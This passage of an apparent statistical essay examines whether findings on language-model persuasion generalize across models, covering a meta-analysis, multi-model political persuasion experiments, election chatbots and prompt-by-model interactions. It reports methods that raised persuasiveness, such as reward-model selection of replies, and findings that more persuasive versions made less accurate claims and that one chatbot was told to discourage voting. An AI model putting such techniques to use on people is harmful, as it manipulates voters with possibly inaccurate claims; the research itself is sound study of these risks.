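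News coverage of the conspiracy study sometimes named the model tested and sometimes referred to AI in general. Nieman Lab first asked whether "an AI chatbot" could talk people out of their beliefs, then named GPT-4 Turbo. MIT Sloan called GPT-4 Turbo OpenAI's most advanced language model, a description that was soon out of date. It also wrote that personalized arguments and vast amounts of information were now "readily available through generative AI". A reader could easily conclude from this that any chatbot would have the same effect.

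### Why pooling the studies does not solve the problem

Pooling studies that each tested a different model might provide the missing sample of models. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined experiments that directly compared language models with human persuaders. Its seven papers, selected from 112 records, provided 12 estimates from 17,422 participants. The experiments include Salvi's debates, the Claude quiz experiment and the GPT-3 policy messages. The search ended in May 2025, and the newest model in the analysis is Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

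On average, the models were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than humans (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09), so neither had a clear advantage. But the estimates varied far more than chance differences between participants would explain. I², the percentage of the variation between estimates that reflects real differences between experiments, was 76%. From these figures, the prediction interval for a new experiment would be very roughly −0.2 to 0.3. This range can't be attributed to differences between models alone, because the experiments also differed in topic, format, participants and human comparison.

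Hölbling and colleagues tried to find out how much of the variation was due to the model. When they grouped the estimates by model alone, the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.596). When they added the experiments' format and topic to the analysis, the three factors together accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. In this combined analysis, the models did differ significantly, with GPT-3 more persuasive than GPT-4, and GPT-4 more persuasive than Claude. They warn that the analysis may be overfitted, with so many terms that it fits random noise in a small dataset. It also does not show how much of the variation was due to the model alone.

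The way the models are distributed across the papers explains why.

| Models | Estimates | Papers | Format | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 5 | 3 | Single messages | Health, politics, propaganda |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 2 | Single messages on health, live debates on politics | Health, politics |
| Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 2 | Live conversations | Politics, quiz questions |

Every estimate for GPT-3 comes from single messages and every estimate for Claude comes from live conversations, so the format of the experiment could explain any difference between them. No paper contributes estimates from more than one of the three groups, so models are nested within papers. Anything specific to a research team, such as how it recruits participants or chooses the human persuaders, can therefore look like an effect of the model.

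The combined analysis cannot remove this confounding. Each of the seven papers has its own combination of model, format and topic. The equation has six coefficients, which is almost enough to fit a separate average for each paper, so it would account for much of the variation between papers whatever the cause.

For example, the combined analysis estimates that GPT-3 is 0.22 standard deviations more persuasive than GPT-4. This number is the difference between the average results of two papers on health. In one, people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated how effective short pro-vaccination messages by GPT-3 seemed. In the other, people on Prolific read longer stories by GPT-4 and reported their support for a policy or their intentions. Any of these differences in participants, outcome, text length or text type could have produced the result.

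Study year is also confounded with the model tested. Researchers used GPT-3 in early experiments and Claude in recent ones, and over the same period they moved from single messages to live conversations. When Hölbling and colleagues added the studies in date order, the pooled estimate shifted from a slight advantage for humans to about no difference. They note that this shift may reflect changes in how researchers used the models rather than in the models themselves.

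More single-model papers would narrow the interval around the pooled average, but would do little to distinguish between these explanations unless different teams tested the same models in the same formats. If several teams each tested the same two or three models, a meta-analysis could compare the models within each paper, where the topic, participants and procedure are the same.

### When one model is enough

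A study of one model can support a claim about what AI is able to do, so Salvi and colleagues needed only one version of GPT-4 to show that an AI debater can outperform ordinary people. The title of the policy-message study likewise claims only that AI-written messages "can persuade", and two old models are enough to support that.

The conspiracy research can also be defended on the grounds that its main conclusion is about people. Costello and colleagues wanted to know whether believers would change their minds if they heard good evidence against their theory. On this view, the model is an instrument for delivering evidence, and the study doesn't need to sample several models as long as the one it uses works, just as a drug trial doesn't need to sample syringes.

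*Just the Facts* tests this view by changing one feature of the dialogue at a time. When the prompt forbade evidence and reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard dialogue. It fell by 9 to 14 points when the researchers told participants that the AI would try to persuade them, presented the conversation as a debate, told the model to inform rather than persuade, or had it write about half as much. If evidence is what changes people's minds, any model that supplies it should have a similar effect. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might do as well if they had comparable evidence.

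This argument depends on the mechanism being the same in other models. All of these variations used GPT-4 Turbo, and the researchers did not repeat the condition without evidence when they moved to GPT-5.2. Another model might be more persuasive without evidence, perhaps because it tells better stories, or might cite facts despite the instruction. The instruction also removed several things at once, including specific facts, sources and logical argument. Repeating both the standard dialogue and the version without evidence on another developer's model would test the mechanism much more directly than repeating the standard dialogue alone.

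## Two persuasion experiments that tested 24 and 19 models

In the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, differences between models are confounded with differences between studies. An experiment that tests many models with the same procedure avoids this problem. Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford led two of the largest such experiments, with overlapping teams. The first used single written messages and the second used conversations.

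### 720 messages from 24 models

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 25,982 US adults how much they agreed with one of ten policy positions, such as abolishing the electoral college. Before answering, 75% read a message of about 200 words written by a language model, 5% read one written by a person, and 20% read nothing. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, between people who read a message and people who read nothing.

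All 24 models wrote about all ten issues, so models and issues are crossed, with 240 combinations. Each model wrote three messages on each issue, using three slightly different prompts, for a total of 720 messages. Each message belongs to one combination, so messages are nested within combinations. Crossing keeps the comparison between models fair, because an issue on which people are easily persuaded raises every model's average. With only one message per prompt in each combination, a prompt's effect in that combination cannot be separated from chance variation between messages.

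Twenty-two of the 24 models were open models from five families, with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The researchers used the same 10,000 examples to train all 22 to follow instructions. The other two, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were commercial models whose sizes are secret. The researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each and got similar results with other assumptions.

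In the preprint *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), the researchers divided the models into four groups by size and assigned the same number of readers to each group. There were 14 models in the group of smallest models and two in the group of largest, so each small model had about 350 readers and each of the two commercial models had about 2,400. Each message by a small model had about 12 readers.

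The first stage of the analysis estimated each message's effect separately. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, an estimate from 12 readers has a standard error of about 7 points, so many of the 720 estimates are mostly noise. The second stage combined them in a random-effects meta-analysis, which accounts for the error in each estimate and for the control group shared by all messages on an issue. It treated messages, models and issues as random factors and used the logarithm of model size as a predictor.

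Messages from a model of average size (37.9 billion parameters) moved opinion by an average of 5.77 percentage points (95% interval 4.07 to 7.48). The table shows how much this effect varied and how much each source of variation adds to the squared standard error of the average effect.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation (95% interval) | Number tested | Added to the squared standard error |
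|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 3.42 pp (2.86 to 3.98) | 720 | 0.016 |
| Models, after allowing for size | 0.98 pp (0.11 to 1.77) | 24 | 0.040 |
| Issues | 2.32 pp (1.21 to 4.41) | 10 | 0.538 |

The last column is the squared standard deviation divided by the number tested. The published interval implies a total variance of about 0.76, so the choice of ten issues accounts for roughly 70% of the uncertainty. Testing 20 issues instead of ten would have cut the standard error from about 0.87 to 0.70 pp, while testing 100 models instead of 24 would hardly have narrowed the interval.

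The same figures show the risk of using only one message. The three variances combined give a standard deviation of 4.25 pp, so if a study tested one message by one model of average size on one issue, the message's true effect could lie anywhere from about −2.6 to 14.1 pp. Nearly two thirds of the combined variance comes from the message and about 5% from the model.

That 5% probably understates how much models differ in general. It leaves out differences due to size, and 22 of the 24 models had the same instruction training. The analysis also has no separate term for a model that is unusually persuasive on a particular issue, so part of any such advantage counts as variation between messages. The prediction interval for another model of average size, with the same training and writing about the same ten issues, would be roughly 3.5 to 8.0 pp. A commercial model with its developer's own training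 could easily fall outside that range.

None of the models was significantly more persuasive than the human messages, but this comparison rests on much less material. There were only ten human messages, one per issue, and the researchers had chosen ones that had persuaded people in earlier research.

### How much a larger model adds

Persuasiveness rose by 1.26 pp (0.65 to 1.87) for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of model size, or about 2.9 pp for a tenfold increase in size and 0.9 pp for a doubling. Adding the same number of parameters therefore has less effect on a larger model. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters adds 2.9 pp, but adding another 63 billion adds only 0.8 pp.

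Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. This is limited evidence that the models are equally persuasive, because only about 350 people read Qwen1.5-7B's messages. An interval that accounts for variation among people and among each model's 30 messages would extend about 3 percentage points on each side of the estimated difference.

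Larger models may be more persuasive partly because they are better at completing the task. The researchers scored task completion from 0 to 3, giving a message one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the correct side. Models that averaged 2 or less did not persuade people, and the two commercial models scored 3. After the researchers adjusted for this score, model size no longer significantly predicted persuasion. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers did not randomize size or task completion, so other differences between the models could explain the pattern. If this explanation is correct, part of the trend comes from very small models that failed to write a relevant argument, and few people would use those models for persuasion.

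Predictions for larger models depend heavily on the shape of the curve. The researchers compared several curves by leaving out one model at a time, fitting each curve to the other 23 and predicting the missing one. The average errors were 1.40 points for a log-logistic curve, which levels off, 1.47 for the preregistered logarithmic curve and 1.51 for a power law. All three predict an untested model about equally well within the range of sizes studied, but their predictions diverge beyond it. For a model with 30 trillion parameters, a hundred times the assumed size of the commercial ones, the log-logistic curve implies a gain of 1.25 pp, the power law as much as 5 pp, and the slope of 1.26 implies 5.8 pp.

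The published paper is more careful about this than the preprint. Its title no longer includes "log scaling law", and its abstract changes the claim that larger models "will not much increase" persuasiveness to "may not".

### Nineteen models in conversation

The GPT-4o result of 11.76 pp comes from the second project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Its three experiments ran between December 2024 and May 2025 and collected 76,977 sets of responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part in more than one experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues give 76,977 as the number of participants.

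In discussing how far their results generalize, the researchers point to their unusually large and varied sample of 707 issues and 19 models, but no single finding is based on all 19 models.

| Finding | Models behind it |
|---|---|
| Larger models persuade more | 17, of which the researchers tuned ten for conversation |
| Training for persuasion helps open models | 2, both versions of Llama 3.1 |
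| Training for persuasion helps commercial models a little | 5, four from OpenAI and one from xAI |
| Conversations persuade more than single messages | 2, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 |
| Part of the effect lasts a month | 1, GPT-4o of August 2024 |

The first experiment compared 13 models, more than either of the other two, but on only ten issues. The other 697 issues come from later conversations, which involved fewer models.

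The researchers measured a model's size by the computation used in its initial training, which depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of text. Each tenfold increase in computation added 1.59 pp across all models. The gain was 1.83 pp (interval 1.42 to 2.25) among models that the researchers had tuned identically, but there was no clear gain among those tuned by their developers (0.32 pp, −1.18 to 1.85). A direct comparison of the two groups suggests that the gain is 1.39 pp smaller for developer-tuned models, although the interval for this difference (0.11 to 2.72) only just excludes zero.

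### Persuasion training and persuasion strategies

After the initial training, developers adjust a model's behaviour in a stage called post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of post-training aimed at persuasion. One trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This increased the effect of the Llama models by 0.26 pp, but the increase was not significant. The other used a reward model, a second AI model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. The persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the reward model chose one. This added 2.32 pp (1.89 to 2.75).

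The smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, gained the most, rising from 5.93 to 8.97 pp, about the same as GPT-4o's 8.55 pp in that experiment. This is the gain behind the abstract's statement that post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. The researchers conclude that even people with few resources could build a highly persuasive system. But the reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations. Participants talked to a small Llama model while the GPT-4o reward model chose its replies, so the result does not show what the small model could do without access to the larger one. For the same reason, this deployment and GPT-4o are not independent examples of persuasive AI.

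Commercial models gained much less from the reward model, an average of 0.63 pp (0.21 to 1.05). The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

Each conversation was also randomly assigned one of eight strategies. Each strategy was used with many models and issues, so an unusual model or issue cannot explain the average differences between strategies. The table compares seven of the strategies with the eighth, a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

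| Strategy | Difference from the basic instruction (pp) |
|---|---|
| Giving facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Choosing freely among all the strategies | +1.37 |
| Using techniques from parliamentary debates | +1.26 |
| Showing that other people agree | +0.04 |
| Telling stories | −0.02 |
| Appealing to the listener's moral values | −0.78 |
| Drawing out the listener's views before arguing | −1.53 |

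The interval for facts and evidence runs from 1.84 to 2.75 pp, and the standard deviation across all eight strategies is about 1.2 pp. The researchers chose the strategies from theories of persuasion, so it is hard to say what population they represent, and treating them as fixed makes more sense. The averages also hide differences between models. For example, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found that the same information prompt made GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

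### Two versions sold as GPT-4o

The third experiment used four commercial deployments without persuasion training, each with all eight strategies.

| Deployment | Effect (pp) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.62 | 0.41 |
| Grok-3 | 9.05 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.51 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.76 | 0.43 |

The least and most persuasive of the four models are both versions of GPT-4o. In a direct comparison, the newer version moved opinion by 3.15 pp more than the older one (2.32 to 3.99). The article emphasizes a larger difference, 3.50 pp, which also includes conversations in which the reward model chose the replies. Both differences exceed the 1.59 pp that the researchers predict from ten times as much computation, and are about as large as the 3.19 pp they predict from a hundred times as much.

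The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. All three experiments included the August 2024 version, and its estimated effects were 8.43, 8.45 and 8.62 pp, even though the set of issues changed after the first experiment. This agreement also suggests that the procedure gives stable results when the version stays the same. If a study reported only "GPT-4o", readers could not tell whether to expect an effect of about 8.5 or nearly 12 pp.

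The versions also differed in accuracy. The newer version's share of accurate claims in the conversations was 12.5 percentage points lower, as rated by a language model with web search whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the differences between the versions to post-training because the versions appear to be equal in scale. This is plausible, but OpenAI has not published what it changed.

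A second pair of models is further evidence that post-training matters. The first experiment included two versions of Qwen1.5-72B, one tuned for conversation by the researchers and the other by its developer, Alibaba. Both had the same amount of initial training. The researchers' version moved opinion by 6.26 percentage points and Alibaba's by 8.68, a difference of about three standard errors.

The earlier study of single messages had found no sign of this. In a pilot with 2,325 people, the researchers compared three of their own versions of Llama-2-7B with Meta's tuned version and found no significant differences. But each version had fewer than 600 readers, even before subtracting a control group, so the pilot could easily have missed a difference of 2 pp. Post-training may also matter more in a conversation, where a model has to respond to what a person says.

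### Intervals from four deployments

The four deployments make it possible to calculate the intervals that the earlier sections described. Their average effect is

(8.62 + 9.05 + 10.51 + 11.76) / 4 = 9.99 pp.

The squared differences from this average add up to 6.16. Dividing by 3, one less than the number of deployments, gives a variance of 2.05 and a standard deviation of 1.43 pp. The standard error of the average is 1.43/√4, or 0.72 pp. With three degrees of freedom the multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18, so the confidence interval for the average model is

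9.99 ± 3.18 × 0.72, or about 7.7 to 12.3 pp.

The prediction interval for a new model is

9.99 ± 3.18 × 1.43 × √(1 + 1/4), or about 4.9 to 15.1 pp.

An analysis that accounts only for the sampling of people gives a much narrower range. All four effects come from comparisons with the same control group, so if that group happened to give unusually low ratings, all four would be too high. The supplement gives the standard error of each effect, which includes the control group's error, and the standard errors of direct comparisons between models, which do not. Together they imply that the control group contributes a standard error of about 0.29 pp. Averaging over the four deployments reduces the error from their own groups but not the error from the shared control group, so the standard error of the average is about 0.35 pp.

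| Interval | Range (pp) |
|---|---|
| Average of these four deployments, counting only people | 9.3 to 10.7 |
| Average model, counting people and models | 7.7 to 12.3 |
| A new model | 4.9 to 15.1 |

The second interval is more than three times as wide as the first, even though the experiment had almost 20,000 participants.

The standard deviation of 1.43 slightly overstates how much the deployments differ, because the finite number of people in each group adds chance variation. Based on the supplement's figures, the average squared error of the four groups is about 0.13. Subtracting this from the variance of 2.05 leaves 1.92, which lowers the estimate of τ, the between-model standard deviation, to 1.39 pp. The correction excludes the control group's error because it moves all four effects together and so doesn't add to the differences between them.

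For the same reason, the interval for the average model is slightly too narrow. The control group's error affects the average of the four effects but not their spread. Including this error widens the interval by about 0.2 pp on each side. With both corrections, the prediction interval runs from 4.9 to 15.0 pp, almost the same as before.

The small number of deployments is a much larger problem. If models' effects are normally distributed, the 95% interval for τ runs from about 0.8 to 5.3 pp. The prediction interval therefore ranges from a modest effect to one larger than any deployment achieved.

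### Why the four are not independent

These calculations treat the four deployments as independent draws from a population of models, but three come from OpenAI, and two of those are versions of the same product. Although related models usually resemble each other, these two versions differ more than any other pair. They are still not independent, since they probably share most of their initial training, and OpenAI decided how the later one should differ from the earlier one.

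One could average the two versions of GPT-4o and treat them as a single model with an effect of 10.19 pp. Together with GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, this gives an interval of 8.0 to 11.8 pp for the average model and 6.1 to 13.7 pp for a new one. Both intervals are narrower than before, even with only three models, because averaging hides the largest difference in the data. People talk to a specific version rather than an average of two, so the narrower prediction interval would mislead anyone who wanted to know about the next release.

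A better analysis keeps the versions separate and also accounts for the developer. If the total variance is 2.05 and half of it lies between developers, then with three deployments from OpenAI and one from xAI, the standard error due to sampling models rises from 0.72 to 0.95 pp. The assumed share of half can't be checked with these data, because there are only two developers and one of them supplied a single model. Estimating the variation between developers from these data would leave one degree of freedom, which means a multiplier of 12.7 and an interval of about ±12 pp.

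The uncertainty is therefore at least as wide as the interval of 7.7 to 12.3 percentage points. This interval applies to leading commercial models from early 2025 that argued about British politics using a mix of eight strategies.

### Regression on a property of the model

A random effect describes how much models differ without explaining why. Both studies go further and use a property of the models, their size or training computation, to predict how persuasive each one will be. For model j, the equation is

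effect of model j = α + β × log₁₀(computation of model j) + r_j + chance error.

Here β is the gain from a tenfold increase in computation, and r_j is whatever makes model j better or worse than expected from its computation. The random effect now applies only to r_j. If computation explains much of the variation among models, r_j will vary little and predictions for a new model will be more precise. The predictions will also be specific to that model, because a researcher can enter its computation instead of treating the model as a random draw.

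This works well for the ten models that the researchers tuned identically in the first conversation experiment. Their effects range from 1.24 pp for the smallest to 8.70 pp for the largest, with a standard deviation of 2.55 pp. Fitting a straight line to the ten points reduces the unexplained standard deviation to 0.82 pp, part of which comes from the limited number of people who talked to each model.

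The same method fails for the four commercial deployments in the third experiment. A line through them falls by 0.7 pp for each tenfold increase in computation. Fitting this line raises the unexplained standard deviation from 1.43 to 1.69 pp, because computation explains almost none of the variation and estimating the slope uses one of the three degrees of freedom. No other curve could do much better, because the two GPT-4o versions have the same estimated computation. Any prediction based on computation alone must be the same for both, so it must be wrong by at least 1.57 pp for at least one of them.

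Commercial models differ in post-training as well as in computation, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two. Computation will look more important than it is if a company gives its largest models its best post-training, and less important if it gives its newest methods to a mid-sized model that it updates often. Tuning the open models identically removes this confounding, but the slope then measures the effect of computation when post-training stays the same, and post-training usually changes from one commercial release to the next.

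The computation figures for commercial models are also uncertain. Most are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, and the figure for GPT-4.5 relies on remarks by industry insiders. Random errors in a predictor tend to flatten its estimated slope, which may partly explain the weak trend among developer-tuned models.

The number of factual claims a model makes may be a more useful property than computation. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the claims in each conversation and found that strategies which produced more claims persuaded more, by about 0.30 pp per extra claim (0.23 to 0.38). Claim counts explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions, and 75% across those with developer-tuned models. Unlike computation, claim counts can distinguish the two versions of GPT-4o. With the information prompt, the newer version made more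 than 25 claims per conversation, and its advantage in persuasion was greatest under that prompt. A researcher could count a new model's claims in a small pilot and use the count to predict its effect.

Claim counts are also confounded, because a strategy that adds facts also changes the length, tone and structure of the messages. A later experiment by some of the same researchers, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), manipulated the amount of text more directly. It limited some AI replies to about 51 words and delayed them by about 92 seconds, to match experienced human debaters. The unrestricted AI wrote much longer replies almost instantly and moved opinion by 4.2 pp more (2.8 to 5.5) than the restricted AI. This suggests that the quantity of information matters, but the restriction changed length and speed together, so the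 experiment does not establish how much each extra claim contributes.

### A rough check with later models

The 2026 study also provides a rough check on the prediction interval of 4.9 to 15.1 pp from the four earlier deployments. It used the same 0–100 scale but newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Compared with a control group that chatted about a neutral topic, AI moved opinion by about 12.9 pp in the first experiment and 13.8 pp in the second, both within the interval.

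The comparison needs adjusting because the later study always used the information prompt, while the earlier average covers eight strategies. In the third conversation experiment, the information prompt was about 3.0 pp more persuasive than the average of all eight. Adding this to 9.99 pp gives an expected effect of 13.0 pp, with a prediction interval of about 7.9 to 18.0 pp. By this rough estimate, the newer models persuaded about as well as the older ones would have with the same prompt. However, differences in the issues could hide a real improvement. The later study used ten issues that champion debaters had chosen as the easiest to argue.

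The check is also easy to pass. The interval is over 10 pp wide and describes a single new model, whereas the later figures are averages over several models. An average is less likely than a single model's result to fall near the extremes.

The 2026 study sampled human persuaders widely, estimating a separate effect for each of 275 people in its first two experiments, some of them both before and after coaching. None of these estimates exceeded the AI average. From the variation among them, the researchers calculated that a new person from any of the groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of exceeding that average. This calculation accounts for variation among human persuaders, but it compares each new person with the average of the AI models tested, so it does not give the chance that a new person would be more persuasive than a new model.

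## Election dialogues: whether prompt effects carry over between models

In the 19-model study, the instruction to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive on average. Two other teams have since reported experiments on facts and persuasion with different models. One found that chatbots became much less persuasive when told to avoid facts. The other found that asking for more facts made some models more persuasive and others less so.

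### Three elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after three rounds of conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot favoured one of the two candidates, chosen at random. The researchers instructed it to be positive, respectful and "fact-based", and to tailor its arguments to the participant's views and most important issue.

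| Election | Participants | Models | Effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | GPT-4o, combined with Perplexity's AI search | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canada | 1,530 | GPT, DeepSeek and Llama | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Poland | 2,118 | GPT and DeepSeek | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |

The effect here is the difference between people who talked to opposing chatbots, not between a treatment group and a control group, so it is not comparable with the 10 percentage points that commercial models achieved in the 19-model study. In Canada and Poland, each chatbot moved its participants by only about 5 points.

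Lin and colleagues suggest that the American effect was smaller because voters had already heard so much about Donald Trump. Their experiment with 193 Massachusetts residents without strong views on legalizing psychedelics supports this. Chatbots arguing for and against a ballot measure left people 22.7 points apart, so Americans are not hard to persuade on every topic. But the chatbots also differed between countries. The American one used a different combination of models and, unlike the Canadian one, was instructed to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting.

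### Changing the instructions

Some participants in Canada and Poland talked to a chatbot with altered instructions. The table shows how much each alteration changed the effect.

| Alteration | Country | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facts or evidence | Canada | −5.9 | −9.3 to −2.5 |
| No facts or evidence | Poland | −7.7 | −11.8 to −3.7 |
| No personalization | Poland | −1.6 | −6.0 to 2.9 |
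| No advice on how to persuade | Poland | −1.8 | −6.3 to 2.7 |

The ban on facts removed more than half of the effect in Canada and over three quarters of it in Poland. Some of that loss may have come from the models arguing worse in general, not only from the missing facts. In the published review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a referee called one version of the instruction "extremely lobotomizing" because it also banned critical thinking. Another version told the model to focus on a candidate's qualifications without giving specific facts about them. In the conversations, models under the ban also did less to answer objections in advance and to make people think.

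### A reviewer's request for other prompts and models

The manuscript first sent to the referees contained only the American experiments. One referee wrote that it would be stronger with evidence from several prompt designs, more open-ended dialogues or "widely different LLMs". The same referee asked for a thorough comparison of models if the goal was to generalize to language models "as a class of technology".

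Lin and colleagues responded by adding the Canadian and Polish experiments, in which they assigned people to models at random. They found no significant differences in persuasiveness between the models and concluded that their key results were "robust across model choice". In the Polish experiment, a chatbot that received no advice on how to persuade did about as well as the standard one, so they concluded that the effect did not depend on their particular instructions.

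The data support part of this answer. Every model clearly shifted preferences, so the effect is not unique to GPT. But the comparisons between models are imprecise because they use only the 766 Canadians and 523 Poles whose chatbots had the standard instructions.

| Comparison | GPT's effect | Difference from GPT | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Canada | 11.0 | −0.4 | −6.8 to 6.0 |
| Llama, Canada | 11.0 | −2.4 | −8.5 to 3.7 |
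| DeepSeek, Poland | 7.6 | +3.7 | −2.5 to 10.0 |

Pooling the two DeepSeek comparisons gives a difference of 1.7 points in DeepSeek's favour, with an interval from −2.7 to 6.2. DeepSeek could therefore be somewhat less persuasive than GPT or more than 50% more persuasive. The evidence on prompts is also imprecise. Lin and colleagues report that the Polish data favour no difference between the two sets of instructions by a factor of about 24, but that factor depends on how large a difference they were testing against. The interval for the difference between prompts still includes a loss of 6 of the original 10 points.

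The supplement also compares the models' persuasiveness only under the standard instructions. Readers can see how the models differ with that prompt and how the prompts differ on average across models, but not whether the ban on facts reduced persuasiveness equally for GPT, DeepSeek and Llama.

### Accuracy across twelve models

The referee also worried that some models might be more prone to misinformation than others. In the American experiment, the chatbot supporting Trump had made less accurate claims than the one supporting Kamala Harris. Lin and colleagues could not repeat those conversations after the election, so they had 12 other models write a first reply to the opening messages of 400 participants. A Perplexity model with web search then rated the accuracy of the replies from 0 to 100. In a separate test on news articles, a related Perplexity model had agreed with professional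 fact-checkers at least as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

Average accuracy ranged from 38 for Llama 3.3 to 62 for Qwen2.5, compared with 66 for the system in the experiment. Across the 12 models, replies supporting Trump scored 48.7 points lower than replies supporting Harris (interval 44.9 to 52.5). This is good evidence that the imbalance was not specific to one system, at least in first replies. Over whole conversations in the original experiment, the gap was a smaller 22.5 points, and accuracy improved as the conversations went on.

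These checks examine only what models write, and no voters read the 12 models' replies. Accuracy can't be used to estimate persuasiveness either, because Lin and colleagues found no association between the two in their own experiments. The 12 models could therefore differ a lot in accuracy but little in their effect on voters, or the reverse.

### Seven models and one campaign advertisement per issue

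*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* soon tested the information prompt from the 19-model study on newer models. Three Yale researchers gave seven models exactly the same prompt and compared it with a plain request to persuade.

The first experiment, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants and four models: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. The models argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, or against a $15 minimum wage. The second, in November 2025, had 6,157 participants and used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 again, with each model arguing against the participant's existing view.

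The main outcome is the percentage of people who end up on the AI's side, compared with a control group, so an effect of 20 points means that 20 more people in every hundred took that side, not that the average person moved 20 points along a scale. In the second experiment, Claude had the largest average effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. Claude also ranked first on both issues in August. Effects varied even more by issue and side than by model. Claude's effect was 31.4 points when it argued for in-state tuition and 7.1 when it argued against.

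The first experiment also compared AI with campaign advertisements. On immigration, the models had an average effect of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a 43-second video, and all four models beat the video. The minimum-wage video failed to play, so the researchers estimated its effect from an earlier study, adjusting for differences between the participants. The estimate was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the models.

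The researchers conclude that language models outperform standard campaign advertisements. But the study compares four models with a single advertisement on each issue, so the human side has the same weakness as the videos with one child and one adult witness. A better or worse advertisement could have changed the gap considerably. The conversations could also last up to 500 seconds, more than ten times as long as the video advertisement, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the persuader from the effect of the time spent.

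### The same prompt with different models

The information prompt changed the effect little on average, but the results for individual models look quite different. It lowered the average effect by 0.3 points across the four models in August and by 1.4 points in November.

| Model | Month | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
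| Gemini 2.5 Flash | August | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | August | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| Grok 4 | August | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 | November | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 | November | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |
| Grok 4 | November | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |

Of the November models, GPT-5 was the most persuasive with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. This is a model-by-prompt interaction, and two of the models are enough to show how to calculate it.

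| | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Effect of the information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |
| GPT-5 minus Claude | +3.0 | −9.3 | −12.3 |

The interaction is the number in the bottom right corner, −9.4 − 2.9 = −12.3 points. It would be zero if the information prompt changed both models' effects equally, even if one model were far more persuasive than the other. A researcher who tested only Claude would conclude that asking for information makes AI more persuasive, while one who tested only GPT-5 would conclude the opposite. Comparing the models with a single prompt is just as risky, because GPT-5 is 3.0 points more persuasive than Claude with the plain prompt but 9.3 points less persuasive with the information prompt. The information prompt's average effect across the two models is −3.3 points, about 6 points away from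 its effect on either one.

The interaction is unlikely to be due to chance. Among the arguments with the most precise estimates, it was largest for those against raising the minimum wage. The information prompt raised Claude's effect there from 12.7 to 18.8 points and lowered GPT-5's from 18.1 to 9.9, an interaction of −14.3. The published standard errors imply an interval from about −20 to −8. These errors may be too small, because they are about the same as those for both prompts combined, which are based on twice as many people. But even if the true errors were twice as large, the interval would exclude zero.

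The evidence that the information prompt hurts GPT models is stronger than the evidence that it helps Claude. GPT-5 did worse with the prompt on both sides of both issues, and GPT-4.1 did worse on both issues in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with it on the minimum wage but slightly worse on immigration. Gemini 3's result depends on the measure, since the prompt increased its effect on the original five-point agreement scale.

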